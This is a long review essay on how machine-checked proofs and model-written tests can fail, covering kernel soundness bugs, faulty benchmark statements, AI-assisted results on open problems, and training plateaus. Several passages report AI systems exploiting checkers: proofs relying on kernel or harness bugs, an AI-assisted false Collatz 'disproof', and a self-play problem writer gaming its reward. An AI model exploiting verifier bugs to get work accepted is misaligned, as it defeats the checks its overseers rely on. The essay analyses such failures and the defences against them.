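Tests written by language models are often wrong. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), test suites written by models accepted only 4–44% of correct solutions, mostly because the expected results in the tests were wrong. In Rajan's study, 61.9% of the tests that a model wrote to block bad patches also rejected the developers' fix. A simple safeguard is to run each new test on solutions known to be correct. Suites that passed such a check in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* rejected at most 5% of correct solutions, compared with 58–92% for the others.

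Developers can easily mistake a checker's false negatives for failures by the model. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports an audit of one benchmark that found 28 faults in its checkers, 24 of which rejected correct work. The researchers had at first blamed the model in all but one case. When a model's correct solution fails a faulty test, the model is more accurate than the checker on that task, but the benchmark marks the solution as wrong.

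### Soundness bugs in proof kernels

A kernel error can be more serious than a gap in a test suite. If a bug lets a kernel accept a proof of a contradiction, the kernel will accept a proof of any statement, because every statement follows from a contradiction. Logicians call this a soundness bug.

Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, has a public list of soundness bugs. Mario Carneiro, who has built an independent Lean checker, writes that Lean's simpler kernel and multiple external checkers were supposed to keep it from having the same problem. In May 2025 he found a soundness bug in Lean's kernel. Tristan Stérin found soundness bugs in Rocq with AI help in March 2026, and an AI-assisted proof exposed another in Lean that July.

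That proof concerned the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" in Lean. Lean accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust.

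The disproof was false. It relied on a bug in Lean's kernel and an unrelated bug in nanoda. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the Lean bug, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour. The nanoda bug was already fixed in the current version. According to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

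Ordinary proofs could not trigger the Lean bug by accident, because another part of Lean catches the problem before it reaches the kernel, so the bug casts little doubt on existing libraries of mathematics. It is more worrying for proofs from an untrusted source, which could include a model trained to get proofs accepted. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a small example, in which at least three accepted proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on a bug in the software around the kernel.

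OpenAI has also reported soundness bugs to Lean's developers. One of the writers of *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* expects models trained on whether Lean accepts their proofs to learn to cheat. The same writer says it is unclear whether OpenAI found all of these bugs by looking for them.

### Independent kernels and comparator

One defence is to check a proof with several kernels written by different people. Lean's developers list nanoda, lean4lean and nanobruijn alongside the official kernel, and run a public site where anyone can submit another. A proof with an accidental error would then pass only if every kernel accepted it. The Collatz case shows that a deliberate search can still find a separate bug in each of two kernels, although it has to find both before anyone fixes either. The kernels must also be independent. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel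 because its developers had adapted the relevant code from the official one.

The other main defence is comparator, a tool that checks whether a proof establishes the right theorem. Someone trustworthy first writes a challenge file containing the statement without a proof. Comparator then checks that the submission proves that statement and uses only permitted axioms. This catches submissions that alter a definition or add an assumption.

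Comparator doesn't protect against every kernel bug, and the July bug could get past it, according to Lean's release note of 28 July 2026. It also can't check whether the challenge file states the problem correctly. *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025) points out that the person who wrote the file may have formalised the problem wrongly.

### Right proofs of wrong statements

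Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such mistakes in five Lean benchmarks, including miniF2F and ProofNet. They wrote programs that search for common errors and ran them on 13 versions of the benchmarks, about 10,000 statements in total. The programs raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases, the programs proved that something was wrong, for example by finding numbers for which a supposed theorem is false.

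Neither figure is an error rate, because many statements occur in several versions and one statement can trigger several warnings. Half of the 398 proven defects came from one benchmark, ProverBench, whose files contained statements marked as axioms, which a prover could cite without proof. In the main version of FormalMath, the largest benchmark, the programs proved 141 defects among 5,560 statements. The programs can't detect a statement that is true and provable but differs from the original problem.

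Some of the mistakes are easy to miss. One ProofNet statement left out the condition that a vector space has finite dimension. A CombiBench statement had contradictory assumptions, so anything followed from them. Division can also cause mistakes because Lean defines 2/0 as 0 rather than leaving it undefined. A formula that should exclude division by zero but doesn't can have an unintended meaning without producing an error.

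These defects can raise or lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove. Two provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. Other statements were easier than the problems they represented, and correcting those in ProofNet lowered the provers' scores. Harmonic's system Aristotle also solved an easier version of a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős because the formal statement was weaker than he had intended.

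Language models can help find such mistakes, as Aleph did when it identified 28 faulty statements in PutnamBench. But they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, and only 24% of its warnings were correct. A person still has to go through the warnings and decide what the original problem meant.

### A Lean proof and the paper beside it

Even when the main theorem is stated correctly, a Lean proof may not confirm the written proof that accompanies it. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with the Lean code OpenAI published as a formalisation of its results.

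One difference concerns Lemma 8.6, which bounds the derivatives of a solution in terms of those of a given function F. To control m derivatives of the solution, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of F, while the Lean code uses m + 5. Both arguments add up infinitely many terms, one for each frequency k, where k is a pair of whole numbers. If F has r derivatives available, the terms shrink roughly like

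> |k|^(m + 1 − r)

because taking m derivatives costs m powers of |k| and solving the equation costs one more. The paper's choice gives |k|⁻³ and Lean's gives |k|⁻⁴. In two dimensions, the sum is finite whenever the exponent is below −2, so both choices work at this step. But Lean has checked only the weaker bound, and the stronger one in the paper still depends on human readers.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that when a model translates a proof into Lean, the only goal is usually to produce something that Lean accepts, and nothing checks whether the reasoning stayed the same. They don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Their example is the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a GPT-6 model a proof based on the incorrect factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for a Lean version. The model returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation,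 (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean's acceptance of it did not show that the original proof was right.

They also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. Their argument concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often models mistranslate real papers. It also doesn't weaken the Navier–Stokes theorem, since Lean checked a complete proof of the main statement, but referees still need to read the paper if they want to rely on its lemmas or method.

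### Which layer limits trust

For most work, the specification is now the weakest layer. Lean's kernel has few known soundness bugs, and the July bug required a proof built to exploit it. Faulty specifications are common even where people have looked for them, ranging from about 4% of the statements in PutnamBench to nearly half of the tasks in SWE-Gym. Mistranslated proofs matter less if the only question is whether a theorem is true.

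Famous problems are a partial exception. In the discussion that Rute began, Timothy Chow distinguishes well-known conjectures from ordinary lemmas in new papers. Many people can check the formal statement of a well-known conjecture once, and Elliot Glazer thinks they have already done so for the Riemann hypothesis. Kernel errors then account for a larger share of the remaining risk in a proof of the conjecture, so it is worth checking the proof with several independent kernels. For an ordinary lemma, a referee has to compare the Lean statement with the written one, often without knowing Lean well.

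Stronger models will probably find more faults in both kernels and specifications, but specifications will be slower to repair. A corrected kernel protects every proof checked with it afterwards. Correcting a specification usually fixes only one task, and someone first has to work out what its author intended.

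## Solved open problems as evidence

A famous open problem is a good test of whether a system can exceed its checker in the search sense. Many people have studied the problem, so it is probably stated correctly, and nobody knows the answer, so a solution can't have come from an answer key. AI systems have been solving open problems since 2022, and in 2026 they solved some of the best known in mathematics.

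### Searching against a score

DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) searched for ways to multiply matrices (tables of numbers) using fewer multiplications. The schoolbook method needs 64 for two 4 × 4 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 matrix of 2 × 2 blocks, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

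AlphaTensor treated the search for ways to multiply two 4×4 matrices as a game. The game starts with a three-dimensional table of 4,096 numbers that represents the whole calculation. Each move subtracts what a single multiplication can contribute and loses the player one point, and the game ends when only zeros are left. Any finished game therefore gives a correct method that uses as many multiplications as the game had moves. A neural network trained by playing the game and on artificial examples with known solutions finished in 47 moves. The resulting method works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

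FunSearch (2023) used a language model to write programs that construct mathematical objects. It ran each program, scored the result, and put the best programs into the prompt for later attempts. One target was the cap set problem, where the aim is to find the largest set of points with coordinates 0, 1 or 2 that has no three in a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, while the previous best had 496. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so a computer can quickly check the new set by going through its 130,816 pairs.

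AlphaEvolve (2025) applied the same idea to longer programs with stronger models. It found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, and it fitted 593 equal spheres around a central one in eleven dimensions, one more than the previous record. It also improved job scheduling in Google's data centres, recovering about 0.7% of their computing capacity.

AlphaTensor, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve all found solutions that their evaluators could score but not find, but only AlphaTensor learned from the scores. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve left the language model unchanged and improved the programs in its prompts, so their discoveries provide evidence about search but little about training.

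### Two false conjectures

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A simple square grid gives about 2n pairs. Erdős found a better grid, in which the number of pairs per point grows without limit but eventually more slowly than any fixed positive power of n. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture by constructing sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ > 0. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

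Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, explain how the new construction differs from the old one. Erdős built his grid from numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1, and obtained more pairs of points at unit distance by using more primes. The model kept the primes fixed and moved through a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems. Sawin points out that the natural first step, replacing Erdős's number system with a single different one, gives exactly the old bound. A researcher partway along this path would have seen no sign of progress.

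Nine mathematicians checked the argument and shortened it to a few pages. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes two later Lean versions, one of 14,831 lines and one of about 33,000. Both assume two earlier theorems without proving them.

Levent Alpöge announced on 19 July that he had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture with Claude Fable 5, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The conjecture was that a map made of polynomials has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches space near each point, is constant and not zero. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²) has determinant 1 everywhere, and its polynomial inverse sends (x, y) to (x, y − x²).

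A polynomial map refutes the Jacobian conjecture if its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant and it sends two different points to the same point, because it then has no inverse. Anyone can check both properties by calculation. The counterexample that was found refutes the conjecture in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

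### Navier–Stokes and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Whether solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down was one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, announced a proof that they can. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. A spinning vortex then narrows and stretches, and its speed grows without bound in a finite time while the total energy stays finite.

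The written proof is 166 pages long. Soon after its release, the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink said in the Science News article *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* that he didn't think any person had completely verified it. The accompanying Lean proof settles the main theorem, although Bastounis and colleagues found that its details differ from the paper's.

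On 26 October OpenAI published its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for n variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each with three ways to satisfy it. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. Under the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero, but the new algorithm's exponent grows more slowly than n. Anthropic released its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm ten days earlier without human input. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI also released a proof, in every dimension, of the Kakeya conjecture, which is about rotating a needle within a small space.

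### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeros of the Riemann zeta function determine how the prime numbers are distributed. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. Alpöge released his proof of this conjecture on 20 November 2026, after about six weeks of work with Claude.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude divided the work. They started from an argument Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov used a form of differentiation that has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge directed the work towards a substitute, a chain of transformations called theta lifts, and Claude proposed how long the chain should be. For a sum over the primes up to X, the chain needs √X links, so 1,000 for the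 primes up to a million. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he also acknowledged that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his description of them might make no sense.

The proof has 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Its size made independent checks particularly important, and several people and groups carried them out within days:

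- Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem matches the statement of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib (International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes this step).
- Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled every file and confirmed that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms.
- Lean's official kernel accepted the proof, as did the separate checkers nanoda, lean4lean and con-leche. Nanoda took just under 28 minutes and con-leche a little over three, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*.
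- Con-leche and another checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The reviewers also worked from an exported copy, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere (Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)).

The Riemann hypothesis is proved, as are the other results above. The proof also covers a generalised version for the Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions. The Clay Institute hasn't awarded its prize because its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. These conditions don't cast doubt on the theorem.

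Con-leche took three minutes to check a result that had taken six weeks to find. This is a very clear case of a system exceeding its checker at search.

### Formalising proofs that people already had

In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. Dozens of agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). In October Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Dozens of agents directed by Axiom's staff worked through a human proof of about 15,000 pages in 24 days, according to its *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026).

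These are large feats of engineering, but the agents were following written proofs. They filled in the steps that human authors leave out, and the proof assistant could confirm each lemma along the way. A discovery requires finding the proof, often without any sign that one exists. Lance Fortnow remarks in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) that the formalisation of Fermat's theorem attracted little attention.

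Formalisation provides a different kind of evidence. Axiom Math's project exposed errors in the published arguments that human experts had missed, though most were minor. The agents and the proof assistant together were therefore more accurate than the literature they started from.

### How much of the credit belongs to training

It is hard to tell what training on verdicts contributed to these discoveries, because the companies disclose much more about the searches than about the models:

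| Result | What people did | Disclosed search |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance, May | Gave the model the problem | A single attempt produced the proof |
| Zeros of the zeta function, August | Encouraged the model to continue | 650 failed ideas, then about 60 agents for a day and a half; 31 million tokens in all |
| Navier–Stokes, September | Allocated agents and shared their findings | About 10,000 agents for 88 hours; 130 billion tokens |
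| Riemann hypothesis, November | Directed the mathematical approach | Not disclosed |

OpenAI described its unit distance model as a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for mathematics. It began training its Navier–Stokes model on 28 August and was still training it when it announced the result. Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude for the August result. Alpöge did not specify which version he had used in his Riemann hypothesis announcement, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Later coverage mentions only an internal one. In these announcements, neither company described the rewards used in training, how much of the training relied on automatic checkers, or what the base models could do with the same search.

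The Navier–Stokes effort shows how hard it is to separate the possible causes. By OpenAI's account, it went roughly as follows:

1. Staff gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem, some asking for a proof and others for a disproof.
2. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution.
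3. Staff used Codex, a coding agent, to collect the most useful findings from each group and pass them to the others.
4. When a further-trained version of the model became available, staff switched the agents to it.
5. Once the agents had a proof, a different model, GPT-6 Astra, formalised it in Lean in 17 hours.

The switch in step 4 doesn't isolate the effect of extra training, because the agents also had new hints by then. OpenAI had chosen the problem after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, which gave it a reason to persist. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the approach owed a great deal to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had already found singularities with less well-behaved forces. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been developing the same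 approach using several companies' models. OpenAI denies having seen their work before its release, but can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

A proper control would give the base model the same agents, hints and budget. Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. The share for Navier–Stokes is about $6.5 million, and a control would cost about the same. Starting with a smaller model and an easier open problem would be more realistic.

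Anthropic's two attempts at the Riemann hypothesis allow an unplanned comparison. In the first, a staff member who isn't a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Claude failed, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the critical line, up from 41.6%. Anthropic didn't expect those techniques to lead to a full proof. Three months later, Alpöge and Claude had a full proof. The model may well have improved in between, but an expert was now directing the work, and he dated the start of his timeline from a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October. We can't tell which of these made the difference.

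The unit distance result is the best evidence that a large, specially organised search isn't always necessary. But a single attempt can itself contain a long search, because a model can try and abandon many ideas before it writes its answer. Arul Shankar, who read the model's reasoning, saw it move quickly through ideas from many areas and then develop the decisive one methodically.

In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Timothy Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly

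> 2ᵏ + t

because the expert could instead try every possible hint of that length. This is close to Levin's bound, with experts' knowledge built into the language. Gowers guesses that the unit distance proof needs only a short series of hints, beginning with "look for a counterexample", so that wide knowledge and patience could be enough to find it. On this view, training might help by making useful hints more probable, which would shrink k. Gowers also expected AI soon to solve problems that would be harder to explain away, and the events of the following six months support him.

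The successes are also a selected sample. OpenAI found the unit distance proof while testing its model on a collection of Erdős problems, and Melanie Matchett Wood points out that the result doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Failed attempts don't weaken a valid proof, but nobody can calculate a success rate such as pass@k without a record of them.

The unit distance model wrote its proof in prose, and people checked it before any program did. If the model had trained only on final answers and tests, this would be a striking case of transfer to work that its checkers couldn't check. But companies also train models with learned judges of written proofs, as DeepSeek did, so the result doesn't establish such transfer. OpenAI says the Lean work on Navier–Stokes also came after the discovery. Alpöge published only Lean code, and hasn't made clear how much Lean's checks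 guided the search.

### Proofs that nobody understands

Alpöge released no conventional paper. A written version would be about 60,000 pages long, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. In a news report reprinted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author doesn't fully understand. OpenAI's committee of physicists has published about a million lines of Lean showing that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. Mint reports that the committee has withheld the 1,147-page written proof, which its members don't claim to fully understand.

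De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share, follow and gain insight from, so a computer-checked file doesn't qualify. Mathematicians do value proofs largely for their ideas. According to Understanding AI, Tao said in March that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require new mathematics or a new connection between fields. A computer-checked file alone doesn't show anyone what that new mathematics is.

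The reply is that the Lean proof has established that the result is true, which is separate from understanding it. Mathematicians had proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis or its generalised version. Where the new proof covers the assumption, those theorems now hold unconditionally, whether or not anyone understands why. Under De Toffoli and Duede's definition, whether an argument is a proof would depend on how well people currently follow it, so a file that isn't a proof today could become one next year without any change to its contents.

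Mathematicians have also come to understand several of the earlier results. Alon and colleagues reduced the unit distance argument to a few pages and found the original unnecessarily subtle in places. In October OpenAI released a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker statement than the Riemann hypothesis with many of the same consequences, and number theorists soon understood how it worked. One of them, Alexander Dunn, described it in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) as a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas. Researchers posted simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days, as Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already drafted an explanation of the Riemann proof, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題*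 (2026).

Code length is a poor guide to how hard that work will be. Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, lists a third formal disproof of the unit distance conjecture with 1.2 million lines, about 80 times as many as the shortest. It may prove background results that the shorter versions assume. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge calls his own code "full of garbage" and expects much of it to prove unnecessary. Still, a short explanation may not exist, and people can't look for one in a written proof that a company withholds.

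Lean's specification is incomplete for a mathematician who wants to know why a theorem is true, just as a sorting specification is incomplete if it ignores running time. The kernel accepts valid proofs whether they are clear or unreadable, so training on its verdicts alone doesn't reward clarity. Developers could reward shorter proofs, but a short proof can also be obscure, and people still have to judge whether an explanation is helpful.

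## Where improvement stalled, and what restarted it

The announcements of those proofs included little about how training had progressed. Researchers who work with smaller models do publish their training curves, and many show rapid improvement for a few hundred steps and then almost none, although the checker is still returning verdicts. The checker may be the cause, but the model may also have stopped producing new kinds of attempts, or the remaining problems may be too easy or too hard for it to learn from.

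### Loss of variety

Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. It is 0 if the model always writes the same token and about 0.69 if it chooses evenly between two. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. The models had made over 93% of their gains by step 800, a third of the way through training.

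Cui and colleagues found that one curve fitted the relation between entropy H and accuracy R on test problems:

> R = b − a × e^H

The values of a and b depend on the model and the training data. If a is 20 percentage points and b is 65, accuracy is 28.6% at an entropy of 0.6 and 42.9% at 0.1. The maximum is 45%, when entropy is 0 and the model's outputs no longer vary. The researchers used the first 36 steps of training to predict accuracy over the next 200, with an average error of about one percentage point. Three training algorithms produced the same curve.

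The close fit doesn't prove that lost variety causes the plateau, since any two quantities that change smoothly during training can fit a simple curve. Cui and colleagues also note that other researchers have seen different patterns with other starting models or with solutions from outside the model. Intervening in training gives better evidence. Rewarding a token the model already favours makes that token even more likely and lowers entropy, while rewarding a rare token raises entropy. Cui and colleagues therefore restrained the updates for the few tokens that contributed most to the fall in entropy.

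verl's *Recipe*, a documentation page for a widely used training library, gives the results. With ordinary GRPO, a 32B Qwen model averaged 45.8% across a set of mathematics benchmarks. With the more successful of the two new methods it averaged 52.2%, and its score on AIME 2024 rose from 21.8% to 36.8%. A 7B model gained only 2 points on average. The learner caused this plateau, because changing the update rule was enough to raise the scores.

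But variety alone doesn't keep a model improving. In the eight-problem experiments by Rahman and colleagues, the Qwen model gained at most 1.5 points on MATH-500 after its training reward levelled off. The Llama model never got back to the score it had when its reward levelled off, although its answers were more varied than Qwen's throughout training. Llama's reasoning often didn't support its answers, so the extra variety gave training little worth reinforcing. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports another problem with low entropy: the further it falls, the less a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

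Entropy reflects variation in wording as well as in method. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counted methods directly, using a language model to group a 14B model's answers by main idea. The study covered 240 questions, with 16 answers to each from before training and 16 from after. The average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's answers to the same question. In one programming problem, the task was to find the places where one pattern occurs near another. The base model compared the positions pair by pair every time, while the trained model used binary search in 11 of its 16 answers. The base model might also have used binary search if given more attempts, so this is weak evidence that training gave the model new abilities. But it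 shows that a model can narrow its choices overall and still start using methods it rarely chose before.

### Ceilings that depend on the recipe

A developer with a larger budget can simply train for longer. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip) finding out what that achieves. They described accuracy R after an amount of compute C by an S-shaped curve:

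> R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the accuracy at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For an 8B model trained on mathematics, they estimated A as 64.5% and B as 1.70 from the first 50,000 GPU-hours, then continued to 100,000 and found that the model stayed close to the predicted curve. To see what such a curve implies, suppose that the model started at 35% and needed 5,000 hours for half of its gain:

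| GPU-hours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 49.8% |
| 10,000 | 57.6% |
| 20,000 | 61.9% |
| 50,000 | 63.9% |
| 100,000 | 64.3% |

*A and B are the fitted values; the starting accuracy and midpoint are assumed for illustration.*

The second 50,000 hours would buy less than half a percentage point.

Any such ceiling is an estimate that depends on the choice of curve. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, to the same 50,000 hours and got a ceiling of 100%. When they left out the first 5,000 hours, the estimate fell to 74%. Their S-shaped curve was much more stable, but *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) warns that such a curve can't identify the ceiling reliably unless the run is long enough for improvement to level off. Cheng and colleagues also found that the reliability of these forecasts varies with the training mixture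 and the kind of test.

Some ceilings that look like limits on learning from verdicts come from faults that a developer can repair. In Khatri and colleagues' setup, one program writes the attempts and another updates the model. Because of rounding errors, the two programs calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts the updates. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%.

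Khatri and colleagues found that allowing attempts of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the performance ceiling. A larger model overtook their 8B model's results with a sixth of the smaller model's training compute. But once they had combined their best choices, undoing any one of them barely moved the ceiling. This may explain why *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) lists the training objective among the choices that mainly affect speed, while Khatri and colleagues had seen it raise the ceiling by a large margin in a weaker recipe.

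So the learner caused much of this plateau too, if we count the software around it as part of the learner. The checker may have caused some of the rest. Khatri and colleagues judged answers with automatic matchers such as Math-Verify, which reject some right answers, so even a perfect model would have scored below 100%. They did not estimate how many of the missing 35.5 points were due to these wrong rejections.

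### Running out of useful problems

Expert iteration also slows down once every attempt at the remaining problems fails. The model can then train on variants of those problems, as AlphaProof does, or on solutions written by a stronger teacher. It can also write its own problems, which researchers call self-play.

Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma built such a system for Lean in 2025, the Self-play Theorem Prover (STP). One language model plays two roles:

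1. As conjecturer, it reads a theorem that it has already proved and writes a related statement.
2. As prover, it attempts the new statement, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The prover trains on the accepted proofs.
4. The conjecturer trains to write statements that the current prover can only just prove, as *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) describes.

As the prover improves, a statement has to be harder to count as barely provable, so the supply of suitable statements should keep up with the model. However, *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that STP's conjectures tend to cluster in a few topics even when the starting theorems are diverse, and that the constantly changing training data can make the process unstable.

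*Absolute Zero* (2025) applies the idea to Python programs, and the model starts without any tasks written by people. For example, if the model writes a program that doubles a number and adds 1, and chooses 4 as the input, the system runs the program and gets 9. It can then set three kinds of task: work out the output from the program and the input, find an input that gives 9, or write the program from examples such as 4 → 9 and 1 → 3. The system rejects programs that are unsafe or that don't always return the same output for the same input. Because the answers come from running the code, they can't be wrong about what the program does, but this check doesn't ensure that a task is worth learning from.

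That gap becomes important in long runs. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, including Dong and Ma, 2026) lists Absolute Zero among several methods that reward the problem writer only according to how often the solver succeeds. The team tried a reward of this kind while training a 7B Lean prover on 3,323 problems for about 200 rounds, much longer than in earlier studies. The problem writer learned to exploit it. By the end, more than 80% of its statements had conclusions of the form "A or B", often long and convoluted. Such statements can be moderately hard to prove without helping the prover with anything else.

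Lean's verdicts on the proofs were still correct. The faulty checker was the one that judged the problems, since it accepted anything of moderate difficulty, and the poor supply of problems followed from that. Bailey and colleagues made two repairs. The conjecturer now wrote each statement as a stepping stone towards a particular unsolved problem, and a copy of the original model, the Guide, scored how relevant and how clean the statement was. The reward became

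> (1 − s) × g

where s is the share of attempts that succeed and g is the Guide's score between 0 and 1. If the prover succeeds in 2 of 8 attempts and the Guide gives 0.8, the reward is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. A statement gets nothing if the prover never proves it or if it is among the easiest 30% in its batch.

With these changes, the fitted ceiling was 7% higher than for the best training without self-play, with an uncertainty of about 1% in the fit. The system passed that lower ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds. After 200 rounds, the 7B model had solved more of the problems than a 671B model could with four attempts at each. This comparison favours the small model, which had about 1,600 attempts at each problem and trained on them throughout. The researchers also read samples of the generated problems, looked for flaws and rewrote the Guide's instructions, so the improvement drew on some human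 judgement about what makes a good problem as well as on Lean.

The experiment also shows how one kind of plateau can cause another. Bailey and colleagues first tried CISPO, the training objective that Khatri and colleagues had chosen for its high performance ceiling. It did worst of the three objectives they compared, because the prover's attempts quickly lost their variety. This also reduces the conjecturer's reward, which depends on finding statements that the prover proves only some of the time. The best of the three trained only on successful proofs of statements that the prover proved at most half the time.

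Another approach keeps the same problem set but breaks hard problems into pieces while solving them. Kung et al. (2026) describe LEAP, which gives a general-purpose model a plan in ordinary language, splits the theorem into smaller units and works through them using feedback from Lean. Because this changes the search for a proof, any gain is weak evidence of what training on verdicts can achieve.

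### The price of a verdict

Training and search need many checks. If each call to Lean took ten seconds, the 2,538 calls that Aleph made for an average PutnamBench problem would take seven hours to run one after another.

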